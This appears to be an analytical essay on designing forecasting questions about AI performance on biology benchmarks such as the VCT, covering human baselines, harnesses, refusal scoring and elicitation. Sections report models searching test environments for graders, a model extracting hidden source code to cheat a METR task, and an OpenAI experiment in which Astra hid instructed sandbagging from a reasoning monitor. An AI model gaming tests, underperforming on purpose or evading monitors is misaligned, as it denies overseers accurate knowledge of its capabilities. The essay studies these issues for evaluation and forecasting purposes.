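Ho and Berg reviewed the biology tests of eight AI developers. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight developers had published no biology results. Where developers used other methods, outsiders often couldn't tell what the results meant. In one Anthropic trial, the threshold for concern was five times the score of people who had only the internet, and those people scored 25%. That put the threshold at 125%, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 100%, and Anthropic hadn't explained the scale. In autumn 2025, *What do model reports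 say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found that developers generally seldom gave good examples of their test questions or full details of how they got the best performance from their models.

Ho and Berg describe an asymmetry that matters more to forecasters. A model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but a model that does well may or may not be dangerous, because benchmarks leave out so much of the real task. Sceptics emphasise the omission of somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire only through hands-on practice, and of access to a laboratory, which is expensive to set up and difficult to acquire unnoticed.

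Ho and Berg take both objections seriously but find neither decisive, because virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests provide no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Even so, they think Anthropic was largely right to strengthen its precautions in May 2025, because the tests couldn't rule out the danger.

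These two conclusions are consistent, but they matter differently to a company and a forecaster. A company can take precautions because a danger is possible, whereas a forecaster has to estimate how much more likely an epidemic has become. A test that can only fail to rule out danger helps very little with that estimate. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, accept that how benchmark results translate into real-world risk is still an open question.

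### When a test stops being useful

A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and Berg found that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks by June 2025, including WMDP and much of LAB-Bench. Anthropic had described the VCT as saturated too, because its models had passed the experts' average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was still only 43.8%, and the test did go on to separate newer models quite well. But models can reach a milestone long before they saturate its test. They had already matched the average virologist, so a question about whether they would was no longer useful for forecasting.

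The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. OpenAI says TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although Astra scored 63.5% even with every refusal counted as correct. One possible reason is that some of the remaining questions have faulty or debatable answers. Astra did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on SecureBio's pathogen test, and worse on World Class Bio (61.6% against 67.6%). These results could be an early sign of a ceiling or could reflect which questions Astra refused, since SecureBio excludes refusals from these scores.

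Leaked questions cause another problem, because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill. OpenAI has tried to prevent this by writing its tacit-knowledge questions privately and basing TroubleshootingBench on protocols that aren't available online, but this means outsiders can't inspect the questions.

Keeping a test secret doesn't always keep its answers from the model being tested. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to work out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that exactly one always did, from a variable name in the test software that contained the words "single true". OpenAI has since retired the test. Reflection AI found that several models searched their test environment for graders or expected answers during an ABC-Bench task. They found nothing useful, and one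 of the models with a perfect score hadn't searched, so the searching probably didn't distort those results, though it might have in a more carelessly built test.

The answer key can be wrong as well. SecureBio noticed a few VCT questions on which AI models' answers consistently differed from the experts'. Each official answer is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio interprets the models' high scores partly as skill at finding that consensus, learned from the writings of many specialists. If the consensus is mistaken, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. A few bad questions out of 322 hardly affect a milestone set at 31%, but they could make one set at 98% impossible to reach. OpenAI retired another test partly because its answers came from a different AI model's predictions, so a high score might only mean that the new model had learned to reproduce the older model's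 errors.

### Agreeing beforehand what would be alarming

Righetti argued in 2024 that developers should plan for their models passing dangerous-capability tests. He described a pattern in which a model passes a test, critics reasonably object that the test was too easy, and experts write a harder one. He worried that models could become dangerous while decision-makers were still explaining away the latest result. At the time, models matched doctoral students on a difficult knowledge test but did much worse than researchers on the protocol questions in FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, so a developer could still feel reassured. Within a year, Ho and Berg described LAB-Bench as largely saturated.

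Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince almost everyone. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, some with an AI mentor and others with only the internet. Developers and decision-makers would agree in advance which results would justify burdensome measures, such as refusing to release a model's parameters. He expected disputes about who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether the threshold for alarm should be a 5% or 50% success rate, but he thought it better to have them before the results came in.

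Readers of Righetti's essay raised several objections. One wanted a series of tests matched to different levels of danger, so that an intermediate result would call for an intermediate response. Another, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, thought basic laboratory technique was a weak barrier. If that is right, written tests deserve more weight than Righetti gave them, because good advice is more likely to lead to success. A third asked what would follow if both groups did well. The virus would then be alarmingly easy to make, but AI would not be the reason, so safeguards on models would do little to reduce the risk.

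Developers are far from agreeing on what counts as a notable score on the VCT. Anthropic uses 22.1%, the experts' average, while OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. By 2026 the leading models scored far above both thresholds, but OpenAI still described its High classification of Astra as a precaution that laboratory studies might overturn. Passing had at least one agreed consequence, because High models must have stronger safeguards, but OpenAI had never claimed that a pass shows a model is dangerous.

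Companies can also change what counts as a pass. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons once covered models that could significantly help people make such weapons. In 2026 the company narrowed it to models that can replace scarce, world-leading experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the new threshold strictly harder to cross and objected that Anthropic's system card had presented the change as a clarification.

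The narrower threshold is also difficult to test. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's chemical and biological (CB) testing, agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably hadn't crossed it. But the reviewers were uneasy that the decision depended on the judgement of possibly fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for the threshold since May. A forecaster who asks when a model will cross a company's threshold should copy the threshold's current wording into the question, because the company could revise it while the forecast is still open.

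## Choosing the human experts to compare the model with

Anthropic and OpenAI use different marks for the VCT because one company compares models with the average virologist and the other with a virologist at the 80th percentile. Each mark is a human baseline, which is the score of a defined group of people on the same test under stated conditions. A forecasting question about when AI will "match experts" is incomplete unless it specifies a human baseline.

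The baseline could be the average specialist, the median specialist, someone near the top, or the best person who took the test. It could also be a team that discusses each question, the best of several teams, or a consensus of experts' answers.

### How far the choice moves the date

SecureBio ranked models against people by giving each virologist questions from the specialties they had named, then comparing their answers with the model's answers to the same questions. SecureBio reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the first model to beat the median specialist. The other rows of the table show models that SecureBio placed at higher levels. Another model may have reached some of these levels earlier, so the dates are the latest by which each level was first reached.

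| Who the model outperforms | Model | Date | Months after the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median specialist | Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 0 |
| 75% of specialists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | October 2024 | 8 |
| 94% of specialists | o3 | April 2025 | 14 |
| Every specialist tested | Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 or earlier | up to 26 |

The choice of individual therefore changes the date of the milestone by as much as two years. That would matter a great deal for forecasts a year or two ahead, but less for judging the 2025 survey, because models had outperformed even the best individual more than three years before 2030.

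The date of the lowest milestone is a little uncertain. Cai names GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, as a model that matched the median virologist. He doesn't say it was the first, so his account is compatible with SecureBio's earlier date.

Forecasters can't convert a raw score directly into a percentile, because a model's score covers the whole test, while its percentile depends on the questions that each specialist answered. A model could do better or worse on those questions than on the test as a whole. So OpenAI's mark for the 80th percentile can be 31%, even though SecureBio put Claude 3.5 Sonnet only at the 75th percentile with a score of 33.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the 81st with 37.6%. "AI scores 31%" and "AI outperforms 80% of virologists" are therefore different milestones, even if the 31% comes from the experts' results.

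### Why the virologists scored only 22%

An average of 22.1% is surprisingly low for people answering questions in their own fields. The strict scoring is part of the reason, but the answer key is a bigger part. The official answers were set by consensus, so the test measures how often one person working alone agrees with several others. Individual experts did worse at this than SecureBio had anticipated.

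Simple arithmetic shows how much difference several heads can make. Suppose again that each question has seven statements and that a specialist judges 81% of statements correctly, which gives about 23% of questions fully correct. Now let several such specialists vote on every statement, and suppose that their mistakes are independent:

- with three specialists, the majority is right about 91% of statements and 50% of questions;
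- with five specialists, the majority is right about 95% of statements and 70% of questions.

Voting cancels many of the voters' individual mistakes, although none of them has learned any more virology. Real virologists read the same papers and train in similar laboratories, so they share some mistakes and would gain less from voting. But the example shows that an answer key can be sound even though the individuals who might have written it would do badly on the test.

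A less reassuring explanation is that experienced people may disagree about how to rescue an experiment. A specialist who prefers a remedy that the panel rejected gets no credit, even if it would have worked. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as head of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe reports that scientists tend to overestimate their own abilities and how much they agree on supposedly uncontroversial topics. If some of the disagreement is legitimate, part of a model's lead over the experts reflects skill at predicting a panel's opinion, which is less useful to someone with a failed experiment than knowing how to fix it.

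The test does still distinguish experts from novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 60 VCT questions to ten novices with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. With the internet but no language model, they got 5.1% right, compared with 22.2% for the experts. The experts were about four times as likely as the novices to reach the official answer, but they still missed it almost four times out of five, so matching them is a more modest achievement than the word "expert" suggests.

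### Teams and consensus answers

On OpenAI's written version of ProtocolQA, the score a model has to beat is higher if the baseline is a consensus of experts rather than the median expert. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on two of its open-weight models, 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. The median expert scored 42% and the "consensus expert" 54%.

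GPT-6 Astra scored below the consensus. Whether it matched the median expert depends on how one treats refusals, since it scored 41.4% without them and 45.4% with them counted as correct. A consensus milestone would be of little use on the VCT, because the official answers are already a consensus and the people who agreed on them would score 100% by definition.

A team comparison is more practical, and the 2025 survey used the best of five teams. Recruiting more teams would tend to raise that standard. A sixth team of similar ability would have a one-in-six chance of beating the other five (ignoring ties), so the best of five is, on average, at about the 83rd percentile of similar teams. The best of twenty would be at about the 95th.

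Published accounts also disagree about when AI reached this level. The Forecasting Research Institute dates it to April 2025, when o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. In May 2026, Hindustan Times reported that the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, which it described as on a par with teams of the top human virologists. If the best teams score in the high fifties, o3 was well behind them, but if o3 had already matched the best team, the 2026 models were probably well ahead of it.

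Both statements could still be true. The teams may have answered a selection of questions on which o3 scored above 43.8%, or the newspaper may have meant different teams or used "on a par" loosely. Neither the institute's summary nor the newspaper article gives a team's score, so the question remains open. The voting example can't settle it, because real teams would score below the 50% to 70% it predicts, by an unknown amount. The disagreement changes the date by about a year.

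### How much three dozen experts can show

A few individual specialists still did at least as well as o3 in April 2025. If o3 did match the best of five teams that month, the best individuals would have been harder to beat than the best team. That would be odd, and the most likely reason is that individual scores are very noisy.

Hindustan Times reports that "three dozen" experts took portions of the test. That count is separate from the number of virologists who helped to write it, which SecureBio gives as 68 and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* gives as 57. SecureBio's percentiles are consistent with 36 test-takers. Beating 27, 29 and 34 of 36 people gives 75%, 81% and 94% after rounding, and a group of 35 or 37 could not produce all three percentages.

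"94% of expert virologists" means 34 of 36. If the 36 were a random sample of specialists, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 81% to 99%. The interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 75% would run from about 58% to 88%. The data are good evidence that o3 outperformed most specialists of this kind, but they can't establish whether it was at the 85th percentile or the 95th. A question that required a model to outperform 95% of the group would have resolved no for o3, because it outperformed 34 people and needed to outperform 35.

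A model can outscore every expert in a sample and still be worse than some experts outside it. If one specialist in ten is better than the model, the chance that a random group of 36 includes none of them is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. A model that beats all 36 has therefore probably passed the 90th percentile, but a claim about the 99th would need far more people. When SecureBio puts GPT-5.5 in the "100th percentile", it means only that the model outperformed everyone who took the test.

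The number of questions each person answers matters as well as the number of people. If 36 specialists of equal ability each have a 22% chance of getting any question right, and each answers only ten questions, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them gets half or more right by luck. If each answers 50, the chance is below 1%. A "best individual" milestone is therefore partly a comparison with the luckiest individual, and it is harder to reach when each person answers fewer questions.

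On World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of very rare knowledge, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio still put the model in the 100th percentile. That seems sensible, but a forecasting question that required the model to beat every expert, without setting a minimum number of answers per expert, would have resolved No.

Small samples are a common weakness of human baselines in machine learning. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results. Citing recommendations by Wei and colleagues (2025), it says that researchers should ideally choose the sample size with a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. If a model outperforms 94% of specialists, the baseline would need roughly 200 of them for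 the bottom of the 95% interval to reach 90%. That is more than five times the number in SecureBio's baseline, and virology specialists are expensive and hard to recruit.

### Who the experts were and what they could use

McCaslin and colleagues want every report that uses a human baseline to say how many people took part, what their qualifications were, how they scored, how much time they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, the report should also cover recruitment, statistical uncertainty, how the researchers motivated participants, and how long a typical question took. A developer should include all of this even if another organisation ran the test. That requirement would matter for the VCT, because a developer can otherwise adopt SecureBio's 22.1% as a threshold without telling readers where it came from.

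SecureBio required only a year of graduate-level research from the people it recruited to take the VCT, though Hindustan Times calls them "leading experts". Researchers at that level may be a good choice for a troubleshooting test, because they probably spend more time at the bench than a professor who runs a large laboratory. But they may not be the virologists that respondents to the 2025 survey would have pictured on a top team. The test-takers also weren't a random sample, so the confidence intervals above probably understate the uncertainty.

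Zhang and colleagues report that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on language models is necessary because the baseline would otherwise partly measure AI. The ban on colleagues is more debatable, because virologists normally solve these problems by asking colleagues. A lone specialist is a fair comparison if the concern is that AI could replace the one adviser a novice might find, but a team is a better one if the concern is that AI could replace a whole laboratory's experience.

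Different time limits can also distort comparisons between groups of people. In the same study, novices with access to language models scored 27.7% on the VCT, above the experts' 22.2%. But the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, at least three times as long as the experts had. Extra time did little for the novices without AI, whose scores hardly changed as they worked, but a specialist who knows what to look for might use it better. The result shows that AI greatly improved the novices' answers, but not that they would beat specialists given equal time.

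*Pay.* Most of the novices in that study earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly motivated group produces an artificially low baseline, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. In their hypothetical example of a well-reported study, experts receive $200 an hour plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score.

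SecureBio matched questions to each expert's specialties, which raises the expert baseline because people answer only what they know best. A virologist who took the whole test would probably score below 22%, and a model would have reached that lower score sooner. The matching also makes the most quoted comparison slightly uneven, since o3's 43.8% covers all 322 questions and the experts' 22.1% covers only the questions matched to them. The finding that o3 outscored 94% of experts is a fairer comparison, because o3 and each expert answered the same questions.

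McCaslin and colleagues would require a report to disclose a difference like this. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three spring 2025 reports with the STREAM criteria and found that developers did not report such details consistently.

### Why a baseline belongs to one test

The 22% that expert virologists averaged on the VCT is not a reliable estimate of how experts would score on similar tests. OpenAI's model card from August 2025 gives an average human score of 40%, nearly twice as high, on 350 virology troubleshooting questions that also came from SecureBio. The difference could come from the questions, the scoring or the people. A forecaster who used either average for the other set of questions would be badly wrong about when AI passed the average expert.

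Expert scores vary across SecureBio's other tests too. Zhang and colleagues report average expert scores of 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, while experts score under 15% on World Class Bio. Novices with language models did better than the experts on the pathogen test but worse on the molecular biology test, where they scored 25.3%. Whether a novice with AI appears to match a specialist therefore depends on which of these two tests is used, even though SecureBio designed them similarly.

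For the same reason, the revised VCT needs its own human scores. If SecureBio kept some of the old questions, it could recalculate the original experts' scores on those, but each score would then be based on even fewer answers. It could instead test people again, perhaps with more participants and more questions each.

New baselines may not stay useful for long. Donoughe argues that once AI outperforms the most capable scientists, those scientists can no longer supply reliable answers for a test, and the test can't measure how much better later models are. He suggests having AI predict the results of new experiments and checking the predictions against the actual results, so that the answer key doesn't rest on a few people's opinions. This would not work for judging a new theory or a research plan, whose value may take years to become clear, and it would leave forecasters without a familiar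 human standard to name in the question.

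## Specifying the model, its tools and the effort spent on the test

Naming the test and the group of experts only partly specifies the comparison, because the same model can get very different scores depending on which version is tested, which tools it has, how long it is allowed to work, and what the tester does when it refuses to answer. Researchers call their efforts to get a model's best performance "elicitation". Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools and memory and limits how many steps it can take.

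If the resolution criteria don't specify these conditions, whoever resolves the question has to choose among existing scores, and may know which answer each would give. The table lists nine conditions to fix beforehand.

| Condition | What usually gives a higher score or an earlier date | For that setting | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Counting internal and restricted models | Earlier warning | Outsiders can use and check a public model |
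| Refusals | Testing a version that does not refuse | Shows what the model knows | The public gets the version that refuses |
| Tools | Allowing web search, code and the developer's own harness | Closer to real use | Easier to compare models, and less chance of finding the answers online |
| Images | Varies by model | Closer to laboratory work | Models that can't read images can take part |
| Reasoning effort and budget | High effort and a large budget | A determined user would pay for them | Most people use less |
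| Attempts | Best of several | Shows what is within the model's reach | A user who can't judge answers gets only one try |
| Further training | Allowing it | Some attackers could do it too | Enough training produces a different model |
| Tester | Varies | The developer knows the model best | An outsider has less interest in the result |
| Date | Using the model's release date | Dates the ability | Using the test date shows when people could know |

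The answer format can also vary between versions of the same test. OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used an easier form of the VCT, with one correct choice per question, and reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1. On the strict form, SecureBio found that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that the easier form may have been saturated, which would have hidden o3's improvement. The experts' average of 22.1% comes from the strict form, so comparing it with 59% would greatly overstate o3's lead.

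### Which version counts, and from when

A product name can cover more than one model. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept using the July versions in some of its products. A single model can also have more than one name, as when Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. If a question counts only models that the public can use, Mythos 5's score of 56% on the VCT does not count.

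A question about "released" models is ambiguous unless it says whether restricted access counts. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Google gives trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners wider access to its models, but classes this as a restricted release instead of a public deployment. A Google DeepMind vice president told Axios that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without suitable protections. The first model to pass a biological milestone might therefore reach the public late or never, and a question that counts only public models would resolve no in the meantime. Counting internal models would avoid this problem, but outsiders would then depend on the developer to disclose the result.

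Testers often have to work with a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. xAI (2025) ran all its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on a near-final checkpoint, and SecureBio's results for GPT-5.5 also come from pre-release checkpoints. A rule that counts only tests of the exact released version would exclude both sets of results.

The question also needs a rule for dating the milestone. SecureBio plots its scores against each model's release date, which is sensible for showing how fast abilities have grown. But SecureBio published the VCT 14 months after the release of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model it credits with beating the median specialist. If release dates counted, a question opened in January 2025 about when AI would beat that specialist would have been about a past event. Using the date of the test or its publication avoids this problem, but makes the answer depend partly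 on when someone runs the test.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. On the day of Astra's release in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

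ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, so Astra could reuse earlier work.

The two scores also came from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 99.9% two settings lower. At that lower setting it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness, so changing the harness alone added 45 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

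In July, OpenAI had described a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With two memory settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, the model scored 38.3%.

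OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers use. It has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the claim that these settings matter. ARC Prize wants a common harness so that comparisons between developers are fair, and it now reports both kinds of result, labelled. For a question about misuse, OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because a malicious customer would have the same memory features as any other customer. A common harness is better for ranking models, if people compare scores from the same harness. After Astra's release, many accounts compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though the latter came from the Standard harness.

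The harness probably matters less on tests made of separate questions, where there is little to remember. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on World Class Bio both with and without OpenAI's Codex harness, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Long agent tasks in biology are more like the games.

*Tools.* The experts who took the VCT could use the internet, so letting the model search the web makes the comparison fairer, but the model may find the questions or their answers. To guard against leaks, SecureBio puts traceable strings of text in its tests. It also keeps some tasks entirely private, so that it can compare a model's scores on those tasks with its scores on the rest. Scores are harder to compare when the model has tools that the human group lacked. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. The human players had no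 such help, so ARC Prize cautions that the result reflects the model and its tools together.

*Images.* SecureBio publishes VCT scores for the full test and for the text-only questions. A text-only milestone can include models that don't accept images, but it needs the experts' score on the same questions, because their 22.1% score includes questions with images.

### Reasoning effort and budget

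Higher reasoning effort usually raises scores, but not at every step. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at "max". A rule that uses the best score across all settings is safer than one that uses a single setting presumed to be the best.

A spending limit alone could determine how some forecasting questions resolve. Every run of Astra with the Standard harness cost more than $26,000, while four of the six runs with the Provider Adapter cost less than $20,000. A $20,000 limit would have excluded the 62.7% result but allowed the 99.9% result.

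The right level of effort depends on what the tester wants to know. OpenAI runs its August safety tests for things like disallowed content at the lowest reasoning settings, because those account for most use. SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at a very high setting, which is better for finding out what a determined user could get from the model. Some products also require a choice of mode. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model with a single-agent mode and a multi-agent mode.

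If the milestone compares the model with people, both should have roughly comparable time and resources. On a task of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave its models two hours of tool use and a million tokens (small units of text), while people were told to spend no more than two to three hours. In a second version, the models had 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts. Anthropic warns against comparing results from this version with the human scores.

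### One attempt, best of five or a majority

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly, and its attempts are independent. Its expected score depends on how the tester combines them:

- with one attempt, it is 40%;
- with the best of five, where one correct answer is enough, it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%;
- with a majority of five, where at least three answers must be correct, it is about 32%.

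The jump to 92% is so large because the model has some chance of getting each question right. A real model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. If it always answers 30 questions in 100 correctly, always fails 45, and has a 40% chance on each of the other 25, its average for one attempt is still 40%. But the best of five gives 53%, and a majority gives 38%.

Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose that in the first example the tester takes the most common answer and the model never gives the same wrong answer twice. Two correct answers out of five would then win the vote, and the score would rise to about 66%. Voting might therefore help a good deal on the strict form of the VCT, where a question can have hundreds of wrong answers, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

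Best-of-five scoring gives credit if any of five answers matches the tester's answer key, so the score is only relevant to users who can identify the right answer themselves. A novice with a failed experiment would have five conflicting pieces of advice, and judging them is much of the skill the novice is supposed to lack. Choosing one at random would succeed 40% of the time, the same as asking once. The 92% is relevant to an expert who can spot good advice, or to someone with the time and materials to try all five suggestions. It is also reasonable for work that is easy to check, such as a program that either runs or crashes.

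Averaging repeated runs gives a more precise estimate of the score for a single attempt. SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 on the VCT at least ten times and reported a mean of 52.0%, with a margin of 0.3 points. Anthropic reports the highest score from several versions of a model, which is closer to taking the best of several attempts. This gives a higher figure even if the versions are equally capable, because their scores still vary by chance.

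### When the model cheats

A model can also get credit by a route that the tester meant to forbid. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends mainly on what METR does with those attempts:

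| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

A forecasting question about whether Sol's horizon was longer than 24 hours would have resolved no under the first rule and yes under either of the other two. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

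Counting cheating as failure is the more sensible default for a biology milestone, because counting it as success gives a model credit for finding weaknesses in test software, which is a real skill but weak evidence of ability in virology. This default can underestimate a model that would have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. A high rate of cheating should make forecasters doubt the score altogether. METR thinks the rate also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so two testers could get different rates from the same model.

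### When the public model refuses

Refusals and content filters can make a capable model score badly on biology tests, so the public version may not show what the model can do, although it usually does in mathematics. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only" or "railfree" version, which has no learned refusals or filters, but outsiders can't repeat these private tests.

SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening. The version OpenAI was preparing for release refused the task, but the railfree version did better than any model SecureBio had tested before. A question about released models would therefore have resolved no on this task, despite Sol's ability.

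Without a railfree version, the tester has to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI's 60-question tacit-knowledge test shows what is at stake. Astra's two published scores, 63.3% and 90.0%, correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers that OpenAI also put down to caution. The same answers give three results:

- if refusals count as wrong, Astra scores 63%;
- if the tester excludes them, it scores 38 out of 44, or 86%;
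- if they count as correct, it scores 90%.

OpenAI's pass mark is 80%, so the answer is no under the first rule and yes under the other two. The no is probably wrong. OpenAI treats the adjusted score as a pass and notes that earlier models showed a similar pattern.

The other rules for scoring refusals can make a question resolve yes when the model lacks the ability. If refusals count as correct, a model that refuses everything scores 100%. OpenAI attributes some of Astra's large apparent gains to its safety training rather than to new ability. Excluding refusals can also inflate a score. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and outscored GPT-5.5 on the remaining questions, which may have been easier.

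The more of a test a model refuses, the less its result shows about how it would score without refusals. A model that refuses 35% of a test and gets 66% of the rest right has answered 43% of the whole test correctly. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 43% to 78%. If it refused 90%, with the same accuracy on the rest, the range would be 7% to 97%, and no reasonable rule could resolve the forecasting question from that result.

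It is usually clearer to ask about a model's ability without refusals in one question and about its safeguards in another. There is a case for testing the public model with its refusals in place, because they make misuse harder and a question meant to stand for risk should perhaps reflect that. But refusals may not stop everyone, and SecureBio didn't systematically test how well GPT-5.5's refusals would hold up against a highly motivated user. Forecasters also need to know what will happen if another developer releases an equally able model with weaker protections, or one whose parameters anyone can alter.

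### Further training and deliberate underperformance

OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs, a different harness or further training might reveal more capability. Further training could mean removing refusals, practising with particular tools, or specialising the model in virology. Specialising it in virology can turn a milestone about general-purpose models into one about specialist software. A rule that permits further training should therefore limit it and forbid training on the test's own questions, as SecureBio does in its agreements with developers.

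Removing refusals doesn't reliably raise a score when refusals weren't the main obstacle. On OpenAI's test of predicting how mutations affect a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only model scored 0.35. On a test of predicting how viruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only model 0.45. Both models fell well short of OpenAI's marks.

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to detect than a refusal because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary error. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which would have turned a pass into a miss on a milestone set at 75%.

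OpenAI then used a monitor to look for signs of sandbagging in the models' written reasoning. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers from Astra, compared with nearly all of those from Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide underperformance when instructed to, but it is no evidence that the model underperforms unprompted.

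Developers can check for signs of sandbagging. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of sampling 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and having another Claude model look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This is worth doing, but it could miss a model that leaves no sign of its intention in the transcripts. The possibility of sandbagging also weakens Ho and Berg's argument that a low score is reassuring, which depends on the model having done its best.

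### What developers report about their tests

Three recent reports on the VCT show how differently testers handle these conditions.

| | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Claude Opus 5 | SecureBio on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of refusals | Two scores, with refusals counted as wrong and as correct | Includes a helpful-only version among those tested | Filters off, and no refusals observed |
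| Result reported | 55.8% and 63.1% | 59%, the highest from several versions | 52.0%, the mean of at least ten runs |

Opus 5's 59% is between Astra's two scores, so the reports don't show which model is better at the VCT. SecureBio's score for Astra, 57.8%, doesn't show this either, because SecureBio tested a single pre-release checkpoint and excluded refusals. Excluding refusals from OpenAI's results would give Astra about 60%. That is still about two points above SecureBio's score, and the difference could come from the checkpoint, the settings or how each tester identifies refusals.

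Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. In 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 69% on a set of questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, using the consensus of ten answers. Astra's unadjusted score on OpenAI's current test of the same skills is lower, at 63.3%, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI's best model became worse at biology in two years.

Tests with the same name can involve different tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics on predicting whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell would assemble. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples and web search. Anthropic gave its models no internet access and, in the version of the test it uses for its threshold, no training examples. Astra missed OpenAI's threshold and Opus 5 passed Anthropic's, but we can't tell from these results which model is better at the task.

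The comparison with the STREAM criteria found that none of the three reports described elicitation in full. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists OpenAI's elicitation set-up, such as its use of maximum verbosity, among the details the company disclosed. Someone repeating the test would also need to know the exact model version, tools, budget and number of attempts.

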